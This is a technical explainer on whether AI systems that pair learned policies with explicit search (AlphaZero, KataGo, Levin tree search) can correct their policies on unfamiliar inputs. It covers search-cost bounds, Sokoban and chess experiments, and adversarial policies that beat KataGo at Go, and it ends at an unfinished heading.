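# Falling back from learned policies to explicit search on inputs outside the training regime

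## What are learned policies and explicit search, and why combine them?

A computer program can choose an action, such as a move in a board game or the next line of a proof, in two ways. It can run a learned policy, a function learned in training that maps the situation directly to an action. Or it can search by generating candidate actions for the current situation, working out where they lead, and picking the best. Many of the strongest AI systems combine the two, partly in the hope that search will make up for the policy's weaknesses on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are inputs unlike those seen in training. A system falls back on search when it relies more on search because its policy looks unreliable.

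KataGo, a freely available program for the board game Go, combines a learned policy with explicit search. Its neural network takes in the board and outputs, in a single pass, a probability for every possible next move. The program could simply play the most probable move, but it normally runs a tree search first, which plays out continuations of the promising moves and may settle on a different one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that the strongest KataGo network of the time played about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and was already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one pass down the search tree).

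### Paying once or paying every time

Write x for the input, a for a candidate answer and U(a, x) for how good that answer is. Explicit search, also called direct optimization, takes each input afresh and looks for

a⋆(x) = argmaxₐ U(a, x),

the action with the highest U for this particular x. When the next input arrives, the work starts again. Amortized optimization instead fits the parameters θ of a function f, usually a neural network, so that f(x; θ) lands close to a⋆(x) on average over the training inputs. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes two ways of doing the fitting. If a slow method has already computed the right answers, the network can learn to reproduce them:

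minimize over θ the average of ‖a⋆(x) − f(x; θ)‖².

Otherwise training can skip the right answers and score the network's own outputs:

maximize over θ the average of U(f(x; θ), x).

(For a choice among separate moves, the squared distance is replaced by a measure of how much probability the network gives to the right move.) Both expressions average over the training distribution, which causes much of the trouble with unfamiliar inputs. An input that the distribution almost never produces adds almost nothing to the average, so training does not ensure a good answer there.

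The advantage of the learned function is speed. Amos gives the example of a small image model that needs the solutions to 1,024 optimization problems at a time. The learned function produces them in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. This approach is called "amortization" because the computation spent on training is spread over many later uses. The term entered the field through work on probabilistic inference, which means working out how likely various explanations are given some evidence. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used it for algorithms that do computation in advance so that they can answer later queries quickly.

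Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, then applied the idea to human psychology. They pointed out that most inference algorithms are memoryless, so they repeat all the work when given the same question again, whereas people seem to reuse earlier work. For example, most viewers struggle to make out the dalmatian in a certain picture the first time, but once they have found it they recognise it at once on every later viewing. In an experiment, Gershman and Goodman asked 146 people which officers in a military hierarchy were likely to have defected. When a simple question came before a more complex one that contained it, people's answers to the first weakly predicted their answers to the second (a correlation of 0.28). The correlation disappeared when the order was reversed. This suggests that reuse carries the quirks of an earlier answer into a later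 one, and a second experiment found that it also made people faster.

A learned policy pays a price even on familiar inputs. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, describe how one-pass networks fall short of the estimates that full optimization would reach, a shortfall known as the amortization gap. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, define it for policies. Let J(π) be the score of a policy π on the training objective, let π_φ be the policy that the network outputs, and let π̂ be the best policy of the same mathematical form. Then

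J(π_φ) ≤ J(π̂),

and the gap is the difference between the two sides. The comparison is with the best policy of that form, which may itself be far from perfect.

For a simulated hopping robot, Marino and colleagues found that the gap did little harm to final performance but more to the collection of useful training data. They also list a drawback that is more relevant to unfamiliar inputs. A one-pass network gets feedback from the objective only during training, so if the objective changes, the network keeps choosing actions suited to the old one. A search procedure can maximize the new objective as soon as it is given it. Their remedy is a compromise between the two, in which a network guesses an action, takes in the slope of the objective at that guess, and revises the guess several times before acting.

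Chess gives an idea of how far amortization can go. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a leading search-based chess engine, to evaluate 15.3 billion pairs of a position and a move, which would have taken one machine about 8,864 days. They trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. The largest network, without search, reached grandmaster level in fast online games against humans. Memorization can't explain this, because only about 1% of the test puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. But in a tournament among programs, the network rated 2299 on the Elo scale of playing strength, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training answers rated 2711. Some of that gap arose because the network was given only the current board and Stockfish was given the whole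 game, but Ruoss and colleagues conclude that "perfect distillation is still beyond reach" and doubt that size alone would close the gap.

### The parts of a hybrid

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A single network takes a position s and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f(s; θ). The list p gives each move a probability before any search, so it is called the prior. The number v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The part that produces p is called the policy network and the part that produces v is called the value network, even when they share most of their layers, as in AlphaZero.

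Around this network runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations one visit at a time. A visit has four steps:

1. Selection. The program walks down the tree from the current position, at each point taking a move that combines a high prior, a high average value so far and few earlier visits.
2. Expansion. When the walk reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain, the program adds it.
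3. Evaluation. The network computes a prior and a value for the new position. If the game has ended there, the rules supply the result instead.
4. Backup. The program works that value into the averages for all the moves along the path.

When the search has used up its visits, the program plays the most visited move. AlphaZero has the exact rules of the game, so every position in its tree could occur in real play, but it evaluates those positions mostly with what it has learned. This kind of search therefore corrects the policy only where the value estimates some moves ahead are better than the prior at the current position, which is often the case. For example, the prior may give too little weight to a move that leads to a capture three moves later, while the value network can accurately evaluate the board once the captured piece is gone.

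Ruoss and colleagues measured the difference this makes in chess, running each network both by itself and with 400 visits per move.

| Program | Elo, policy alone | Elo, with search | Puzzles solved, policy alone | Puzzles solved, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |

By the usual Elo formula, AlphaZero with search would score about 98% against its own policy without search. The test used standard openings and puzzles from a popular chess site, so it shows how much search helps in fairly ordinary chess but not how much it helps in strange positions.

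The search also serves as the policy's teacher. AlphaZero plays games against itself, and after each one the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game and π is the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The first term pulls the value estimate towards z, the second pulls the prior towards π, and the last keeps the parameters small. The network thus learns to produce in one pass what took the search 800 visits, and the improved network makes the next search better. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, started this loop from completely random play and eventually won 100–0 against the AlphaGo version that had beaten a champion. In the terms used above, the search is the slow solver and the policy is its amortized copy, trained on positions from games the program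 plays against itself.

Reasoning language models have rough counterparts to each part. The probabilities the model assigns to every possible next word or word fragment serve as the prior. Search corresponds to test-time compute, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers or produces many separate attempts. A verifier replaces the value network and judges the attempts. In the simplest scheme, best-of-n, the system draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Some verifiers are exact, such as a program that checks every step of a formal proof, and others are trained models that can be wrong. An important difference from Go is that fixed rules determine what follows from a move, while each next step in a chain of reasoning is written by the same model whose reliability is in doubt. Without an exact external verifier, nothing guarantees that the step follows.

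### The ideal that neither part reaches

In a game like Go the best possible decision rule has a simple definition. Give finished games their actual result, and give every other position the value

V(s) = maxₐ [−V(s′)],

where s′ is the position after move a and the minus sign reflects that the opponent moves next. Perfect play always picks a move that attains this maximum. Carrying out the calculation is hopeless, since Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, a figure that Wang and colleagues take from earlier work on the complexity of games. Perfect play is an intractable ideal: one can write it down but not compute it.

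The chess network above could not store the correct answer for every position, because its 270 million parameters, at 32 bits each, hold fewer than ten billion bits. A short program could in principle compute perfect play by brute force, given unlimited time, but a network of fixed size has to finish after a fixed number of operations, however hard the position. It therefore relies on regularities in the games it was trained on. Suppose that in every Go game in a network's training data, groups of stones with a certain look turn out to be safe. A network that learns "this look means safe" makes the same predictions on every training position as one that learns the actual conditions for safety, so the two have the same training loss. Their predictions differ only on boards that competent play rarely or never produces. A policy's training regime is the range of inputs on which its learned regularities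 hold, and the policy's accuracy within that range is weak evidence of where the range ends.

Amos warns that amortization "does *not* magically solve otherwise intractable optimization problems". In most of its successes, a conventional method could already solve any single instance, and the network only made solving faster. AlphaZero has no perfect solver to copy, so its policy learns from a limited search, and even KataGo's 4,096 visits cover only a tiny fraction of the game. Wang and colleagues assumed before running any experiment that KataGo must have weak spots, because optimal play is out of reach. They didn't know how hard those weak spots would be to find, since self-play should remove the ones that are easy to find.

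### Searching always or only on a signal

AlphaZero searches before every move, so it does not strictly fall back on search. In training it used 800 visits per move, whether the move was an obvious recapture or the position was unlike any it had seen before. A hybrid that always searches does not need to detect unfamiliar inputs. However, it wastes computation on inputs where search is pointless, and a fixed number of visits may still be too few for the inputs that need search most.

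A gated hybrid runs the policy first and searches only when a signal triggers it. If the policy uses c₁ units of compute per input, search uses c₂, and the signal triggers search on a fraction q of inputs, then the average compute per input is c₁ + q·c₂ plus whatever the signal itself uses. With q at 5%, search uses a twentieth of the compute it would use if it ran on every input. However, if the policy gives a bad answer and the signal doesn't trigger, the system returns that answer without searching.

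Amos proposes such a gate for numerical optimization, which checks the network's answers and hands the poor ones to a slower, standard solver. This is practical because testing the quality of a solution takes little compute for many of those problems. Go has no such test, because confirming that a move is the best one would in general require the search that the gate was supposed to avoid. A gate for Go therefore has to rely on indirect signs, such as how evenly the prior spreads over the moves.

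The searchless chess network sometimes played indecisively in overwhelmingly won positions, because several moves fell into the same top category of predicted value and it did not plan from one move to the next. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that if the five best moves all have a predicted chance of winning above 99%, and Stockfish agrees, the program plays Stockfish's choice among them. They could write this trigger by hand because they had already seen the weakness. Writing a trigger for unfamiliar inputs is harder because nobody has described them in advance.

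Falling back to search on inputs outside the training regime can work only if three conditions hold. First, the system must be able to detect when search is needed. Hybrids that always search don't have to decide whether to search, but they must still decide how long. Second, search must correct the policy. This requires the good answer to be among the candidates and the evaluator to recognise it, which is far from certain when the evaluator learned from the same data as the policy. Third, search must make the correction in the time available. A policy that gives the right move a tiny prior also steers the search away from it, and overcoming that may take more visits than the time limit allows.

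## How much search does it take to correct a wrong policy?

The amount of search needed depends mainly on how small a probability the policy gives to the right step, and on how many such steps the solution needs in a row. Search can often correct a single neglected move, but when the policy is slightly wrong at every step, finding the solution can take more computation than any computer could perform.

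### One neglected move

In the selection step of each visit, AlphaZero takes the move a with the largest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

This is the PUCT rule, where Q(a) is the average value of the visits through a so far, P(a) is the prior, N is the number of visits to the current position, n(a) is the number of those visits that took a, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. The second term, the exploration bonus, shrinks each time the search takes the move and slowly grows while the search takes other moves, so the search eventually tries a neglected move.

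A rough estimate of the wait follows from the formula. Suppose that a good move has prior p and no visits, and that the program gives it a starting value Δ below the average value of the favourite, the move with the most visits so far. The good move's bonus is then c·p·√N. Leaving aside the favourite's own bonus, the search first tries the good move when c·p·√N exceeds Δ, which means when

N > (Δ / (c·p))².

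If c = 1.5 and Δ = 0.2, which on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1 is a difference of ten percentage points in the chance of winning, a move with a prior of 0.01 gets its first visit after about 180 visits to the position. A move with a prior of 0.0001 gets its first visit after about 1.8 million. (If the favourite has a prior of 0.9, counting its bonus raises the first figure to about 330 and hardly changes the second.) The number of visits needed is inversely proportional to the square of the prior, so a prior ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many visits. With the 800 visits per move that AlphaZero used in training, the search would never try a move whose prior was below roughly 0.005.

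AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, so a first visit to the good move doesn't change the decision. If the value network immediately scores the new position highly, the search switches to the good move, but that move still has to overtake the favourite, which takes about as many visits as the search has already made from the original position. The correction takes much longer if the move's merit shows only several moves later, because the first visit then returns a poor value and the move's exploration bonus halves. If the value gap stays at 0.2, a move with a prior of 0.01 gets its tenth visit only after about 18,000 visits to the original position.

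Designers can shorten the wait in several ways. *Chess AI* (2021) gives a version of the rule in which c itself grows with the number of visits:

c = log((1 + N + c_base) / c_base) + c_init.

With c_base at 20,000 and c_init at 1.25, for example, the search first tries the move with a prior of 0.0001 after about 260,000 visits instead of 1.8 million. Silver and colleagues also added random noise to the priors during training, which makes the search try some neglected moves early. They added it only at the root, the position the program has to move from, so it doesn't help with neglected moves deeper in the tree.

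The search can also drop the prior entirely. An older rule called UCT uses the bonus C·√(log N / n(a)), which depends only on visit counts. The bonus is infinite for an unvisited move, so the search tries every move at least once. This protects against a bad prior but makes the tree very broad. On an empty Go board, trying each reply to each first move once takes about 130,000 visits.

### When the values are wrong too

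Removing the prior leaves the value estimates in place, and these can be just as misleading. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained AlphaZero agents in small mazes with two walls, each with a gap, and then moved the gaps. When the new route was the mirror image of the old one, standard AlphaZero search did not recover even with relatively many visits. Switching to UCT helped in some of the other mazes but still left the agents far from the best route. The value network still gave high values to squares in front of a gap that had closed. Bumping into the wall carried no penalty, so those values fell only through discounting, the small reduction applied to later rewards, and the search spent its visits on the same few squares. Tamassia and Böhmer got nearly optimal behaviour with few visits by removing the exploration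 bonus, keeping the search tree from one move to the next and forbidding paths that return to a square. Without the ban on loops, the agents almost always failed, however many visits they used.

In the worst case, misleading values make the amount of search needed grow far faster than in the single-move estimate. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) analyses a chain of D choices between stopping and continuing. Stopping immediately gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, and each later stop gives 1/D less than the one before, down to zero. Continuing all D times gives 1, the highest reward in the tree. The prior is neutral, at 1/2 for each option, but all the early evidence favours stopping.

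To send m visits through one position in this chain, the search needs on the order of m² visits to the position before it. This is the same squaring as in the estimate above, repeated at each level. For D = 20, Orseau and Munos's formula gives more than 10⁷⁵ visits, although a full tree of that depth has only about a million paths and a plain exhaustive search would finish quickly. The chain is an artificial worst case, and the proof doesn't cover programs that never revisit a finished path. Still, the result shows that AlphaZero's kind of search has no useful general guarantee about how long it takes to recover from misleading evidence.

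### A search with a guarantee

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) describes Levin tree search, a method with a simple upper limit on how much search it needs. The method suits puzzles and proofs, where a program can recognise a solution when it reaches one. It uses no value estimates, so only errors in the policy matter.

Let d(n) be the number of steps from the start to a node n of the tree, and let π(n) be the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to those steps. To expand a node is to visit it and add its successors to a waiting list. Levin tree search always expands the waiting node with the smallest cost

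d(n) / π(n).

Orseau and colleagues prove that a search can run forever without finding the solution if it always expands the most probable node and ignores depth. In their example, the start has two branches, each with probability 1/2. The left branch is an endless corridor with only one action at each node, so every node in it has probability 1/2. The right branch keeps splitting in two, so the nodes below its first one have probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the solution is among these, the search follows the corridor forever, because the next corridor node is always more probable. Levin tree search instead divides each node's depth by its probability and expands the node with the lowest result. A corridor node at depth four scores 4/(1/2) = 8, the same as a right-branch node at depth two with probability 1/4, so the search soon expands the right branch too.

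Now let n* be a solution and C = d(n*)/π(n*) its cost. Levin tree search expands at most 1 + C nodes, including n* itself, by the time it reaches n*. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, give a short proof, which runs as follows:

1. Along any path, depth increases and probability never does, so cost never falls. The search therefore expands nodes in order of cost, and every node that it expands up to n* costs at most C.
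2. These nodes form a tree. Each of them except the start lies on the path to at least one leaf (a node with no expanded successor), and the path to a leaf ℓ contains d(ℓ) nodes after the start. The number of expanded nodes is therefore at most 1 plus the sum of d(ℓ) over all leaves.
3. Each leaf costs at most C, so d(ℓ) ≤ C·π(ℓ).
4. No leaf lies below another, so someone following the policy at random could pass through at most one of them. Their probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, and the sum in step 2 is at most C.

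If the problem has several solutions, the limit holds for the cheapest one.

The same paper shows that the limit is not wildly pessimistic. If A is the number of actions and d̄ is one more than the average depth of the leaves, then the number of nodes with cost up to C is at least

(C/d̄ − 1) / (A − 1).

With four actions and leaves about 20 steps deep, this is about a sixtieth of the upper limit. The lower bound assumes that the search doesn't merge different paths to the same state; merging them can save a lot of work. Orseau and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Orseau and Lelis that, for any policy, there are sets of problems on which every algorithm needs on the order of C expansions in the worst case. So without another source of information, a better search algorithm can't always make up for a bad policy.

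Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 computer-generated levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The policy was a neural network trained by trial and error on levels from the same generator.

| Method | Levels solved out of 1,000 | Total expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search with a uniform policy, at most 100,000 expansions per level | 88 | 94.4 million |
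| Learned policy, one attempt | 669 | 0.09 million |
| Learned policy, up to 200 attempts | 881 | 5.8 million |
| Levin tree search with the learned policy | 1,000 | 6.6 million |

During training, the network made only single attempts at levels and learned from the roughly 65% that it solved this way. Search then solved the harder levels as well, but the number of expansions varied widely between levels. Levin tree search solved 95% of the levels with fewer than 160,000 expansions in total, while two levels alone took about 3.9 million, more than half of all the expansions it used. LAMA, a general-purpose planner without a learned policy, also solved every level and needed only 3.2 million expansions, because it had no such extreme cases. The test levels were harder examples of a familiar kind of puzzle, so the experiment doesn't show how the policy would do on a very different kind.

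### A problem with 20 steps

Suppose a problem has a single solution of 20 steps, with four possible actions at each step. If the policy gives the correct action a probability of 0.9 at every step, then π(n*) = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 and the limit is about 20/0.12, or 160 expansions. The table shows how the limit changes as the policy gets worse. Its last column gives the limit after averaging the policy with a uniform one, which assigns each action a probability of 0.25.

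| Probability of each correct step | Probability of the whole path | Limit with the policy alone | Limit after averaging with a uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 160 | 330 |
| 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10¹¹ | 1 × 10¹² |
| 0.25 (uniform) | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 0.1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10¹³ |

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second. At that speed, 160 expansions take two milliseconds, 6 × 10¹¹ take almost three months, and 2 × 10²¹ take about 800 million years. A policy that assigns probability 0.3 to each correct action is slightly better than guessing, but it hardly helps search. At 0.1, the policy is worse than having no policy, because a search without one would have a limit about a hundred million times lower.

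The averaging in the last column works on whole paths. Orseau and colleagues define the mixed probability of a path as the average of its probabilities under the learned policy and the uniform one. This average is at least half the larger of the two probabilities, so the limit is at most twice the lower of the two limits. The mixture therefore protects against a terrible policy, but it only guarantees a result nearly as good as uninformed search, which for this problem means 4 × 10¹³ expansions, or 17 years at AlphaZero's speed.

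Mixing at each step suits a different kind of error, where the policy is badly wrong at only a few steps. Suppose the policy gives 0.9 to 19 of the correct steps but only one in a million to the remaining one. The limit is then about 150 million expansions, and averaging whole paths doesn't help, because the uniform policy is much worse on the other 19 steps. If the program instead mixes 1% of the uniform policy into every step, the probability of the bad step rises to about 0.0025 and the others barely change. The limit drops to about 68,000. In the Sokoban test, this mixing reduced the total from 6.6 to 5.0 million expansions. It reduced expansions on the hardest levels and slightly increased them on the easy ones. Mixing barely helps the policy that gives 0.1 to every correct step, whose limit only falls from 2 × 10²¹ to 1.5 × 10²¹.

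Whether search can correct a policy depends a lot on how the policy is wrong. If an unfamiliar input makes the policy wrong about one or two decisions in an otherwise familiar problem, a modest amount of extra search may be enough, but if it makes the policy unreliable throughout, the amount of search needed multiplies with each step.

### Trying again from the start

Many systems, including best-of-n schemes for language models, do not keep a search tree. They run the policy from the beginning several times and hope that one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

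1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. When p is small, reaching a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts. In the 20-step problem, a policy with a 0.9 chance of getting each step right needs 24 attempts to reach 95%, while one with a 0.3 chance needs nearly 10¹¹.

Repeated sampling has a limit similar to that of Levin tree search. If no attempt is longer than d steps, the average total number of steps is at most d/p. This has the same form as the Levin limit, but here p is the combined probability of all solutions within d steps, which makes sampling far better when a problem has many solutions. Orseau and colleagues consider a tree with two actions per step in which half of all nodes at some depth are solutions. If that depth is 20, sampling needs about 40 steps on average, while Levin tree search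 with a uniform policy expands at least a million nodes because it searches all the shallower ones first. When there is only one solution, sampling loses this advantage and wastes effort by repeating attempts that have already failed.

The formula is easy to misuse with an average success rate, because a high average is a poor guide to success on the unfamiliar inputs for which a system needs the extra attempts. In the Sokoban test, a single attempt solved 67% of the levels. If every level had the same 67% chance, five attempts would have solved more than 99% of them, but 200 attempts left 119 levels unsolved. With a 1% chance per attempt, 200 attempts would solve a level 87% of the time, so the chance was probably below 1% on most of those 119 levels.

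Sampling can also undermine the guarantee of a tree search. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) uses Levin tree search with a language model as the policy, where each step is a short piece of reasoning. There are too many possible continuations to list, so the program samples a few at each node and searches only those. Pendurkar and Sharon prove that the limit on search time still holds, but only for answers that remain in this reduced tree. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the program samples five continuations per node. If the correct continuation has a probability of 0.9 at each step, the whole solution almost certainly stays in the tree. At 0.3, it does so about 2.5% of the time, and at 0.1, about twice in a hundred million. If it is missing, more search within the reduced tree cannot find it. The limit also covers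 only the time to reach some finished answer, which may be wrong.

### Replacing one long search with several short ones

The numbers in the 20-step problem are so large because the probabilities of all the steps multiply. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) avoids much of this multiplication by starting new searches along the way. If the program can tell when it has probably completed part of the task, such as by proving a useful lemma, it can start a new Levin tree search from that node. The path probability resets to 1 there, so the improbable steps that led to the node no longer lower the probability of the paths that continue from it.

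The algorithm does this for every node that it visits. A function called a rerooter gives each node a weight, and the search divides its effort among all the starting points in proportion to their weights. For any way of cutting the solution path into stretches, the number of visits is at most the largest value, over all stretches, of

(W / w) · (cost of the stretch),

where w is the weight of the node at which the stretch begins and W is the total weight of all the nodes visited before the solution. The cost of a stretch is at most 1 + d/π, counted from its own starting point. The limit therefore depends on the most expensive stretch, where ordinary Levin tree search has to multiply the stretches together.

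Suppose a perfect rerooter is added to the policy that gives 0.1 to each correct step. It gives a weight of 1 to the start and to the nodes on the solution path after steps 5, 10 and 15, and 0 to every other node. Each five-step stretch needs about 5/0.1⁵, or 500,000, visits, and W is 4, so the limit is about two million visits, compared with 2 × 10²¹ without rerooting. The policy is unchanged, so all of the improvement comes from knowing where the checkpoints are.

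That knowledge is hard to get. If the search also reaches 10,000 false checkpoints that look like the real ones, W rises to about 10,000 and the limit to five billion. With enough false checkpoints, the gain disappears. Orseau and colleagues protect against the worst case by dividing each new weight by the total weight so far, which keeps the limit within a logarithmic factor of the one for ordinary Levin tree search. They illustrate the method with a crude policy on a Sokoban level they designed for the purpose, which has a 25-move solution. The limit for ordinary Levin tree search was about 196 million visits. A simulation solved the level after 1,853 visits, using a rerooter that gives weight to nodes where a box has just reached a marked square and gives less to each later one.

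*Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) shows how a program can create a rerooter without a human designing it. One version groups the states found so far into densely connected clusters, such as the positions within one room, and gives more weight to nodes in small clusters, which are usually regions the search has just entered. Another uses a learned estimate of the distance to the goal. A hybrid adds the two weights. In CraftWorld, a game about collecting materials and making objects from them, ordinary Levin tree search needed 306,224 expansions per problem on average, and the hybrid needed 1,348. The hybrid made little difference in Sokoban, where it needed 1,736 expansions and ordinary Levin tree search needed 1,914.

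Rerooting accounts for only part of the improvement in CraftWorld. Each method trained its own networks by solving problems, so a better search also produced a better policy. A conventional search with a learned distance estimate and no policy needed 1,888 expansions in CraftWorld. In Sokoban it needed 1,201, fewer than the hybrid. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the distance estimate.

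That matters for unfamiliar inputs, because the distance estimate is learned from the same training problems as the policy and may fail when the policy does. Tuero and colleagues saw signs of this during training, when the estimate sometimes led the search into misleading parts of the tree. Clustering depends only on how the current problem's states connect, so it should work better when the learned parts fail. Clustering alone as the rerooter needed 8,803 expansions in CraftWorld, and in Sokoban it did worse than no rerooting at all.

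## Does search rescue the policy on unfamiliar positions in games and puzzles?

Search usually corrects a wrong policy when the value network's estimates are accurate for positions a few moves ahead, and it often fails when the estimates stay wrong further ahead than that. Games and puzzles are a favourable test because the program knows the exact rules, so only the policy and value networks can be wrong.

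### Errors that search corrects within a few visits

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's design, often recovers from a bad prior almost at once. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe a position in which White can force mate in two moves by first giving up the queen. Leela's policy gave the queen move a prior of 16% and a weaker knight move 61%. However, its value network put White's chance of winning at 79% after the queen move and at 36% after the knight move. The search switched to the queen move after 11 nodes and found the mate after 15. (Each visit adds about one node to the search tree.)

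Search also corrected the policy in a pawn ending that no normal game would produce. Leela's policy gave 50% to a losing pawn move and 21% to the winning one, but the value network put White's chances at 18% after the losing move and 90% after the winning one. The search settled on the winning move after a few nodes. Search can therefore rescue the policy in a strange position as long as the value network can accurately evaluate the positions that follow from it.

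These corrections add up over whole games. In the chess test described earlier, search added about 700 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) puts the difference at about 1,000.

### An opponent built to exploit KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for KataGo's weak spots by training a second Go program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary had a similar design to KataGo and started from random weights. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search was modified to take KataGo's replies directly from KataGo's policy network, whereas search in self-play treats the opponent as choosing moves the way the program does. Training began against an early version of KataGo without search and moved on to stronger versions, ending with the strongest one at 131,072 visits per move.

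The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by inducing KataGo to pass while behind on points, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this defended version. Training against the defended version then produced an adversary with a very different strategy. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

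In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, with some of the adversary's stones inside. It then surrounds and captures the whole ring, which decides the game. Human players can easily learn to avoid this, and the adversary loses to amateurs. The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo when the adversary used 600 visits per move.

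| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | Policy alone | 100% | 1,048 |
| Defended | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Undefended | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Undefended | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already superhuman at 4,096 visits. Searching about 2,400 times as much, at ten million visits, raised its share of wins from about 3% to 28%, but takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows rest on only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the overall decline in its opponent's win rate is clear.

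Search helps so slowly because KataGo's value network rates the ring as safe until shortly before its capture. In most games, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99% until late in the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. When a line of search stops too early to reach that point, it adds another near-certain win to the average. The search is also unlikely to explore the capturing sequence, because it picks the adversary's moves using KataGo's prior and values, which underrate attacks on the ring.

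The extra visits add little depth. If a search in effect considers three moves at each position, 4,096 visits reach about eight moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and ten million, about 2,400 times as many, reach only about 15. Real searches follow some lines far deeper than others, but reaching each further move still multiplies the number of visits needed.

Other networks share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman Go programs. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

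### Three defences for KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The old adversary soon stopped working and lost all 50 games against a later network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. It won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000, still by capturing rings.

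Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| More training on hand-made ring positions (KataGo's May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer adversaries | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

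For the defence in the first row, KataGo's developers had gradually added more kinds of ring position, until ring positions made up a few tenths of a percent of the starting positions. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network builds larger, more elongated rings. Another adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and KataGo then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This trick worked less well when KataGo used many more visits.

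The nine-round defence began with the undefended network and the original ring adversary. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo on a mixture of self-play and games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Given at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had already faced. But the last adversary, trained with about a quarter of the computation used to train the final KataGo, still won 42% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. All the adversaries in this series attacked rings, which differed mainly in their size, position and interior stones. Human players find these variants about equally easy to defend against, so KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general principle.

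Search did rescue the nine-round network from another attack. An adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained separately won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Extra search can therefore neutralise some attacks but, as the 42% result shows, not all of them.

The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's main developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The program played at the level of top human professionals with 32,768 visits, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games even when it used twice as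 many visits. They now suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may rarely encounter a proper attack on a ring. They don't rule out that a deeper transformer would do better.

These win rates describe the worst case, because each adversary trained to reach the positions that its target program misjudges. They don't measure how often such positions come up in ordinary games. But search also fails on positions that no adversary has tailored to the program.

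### A forced mate in fifteen moves

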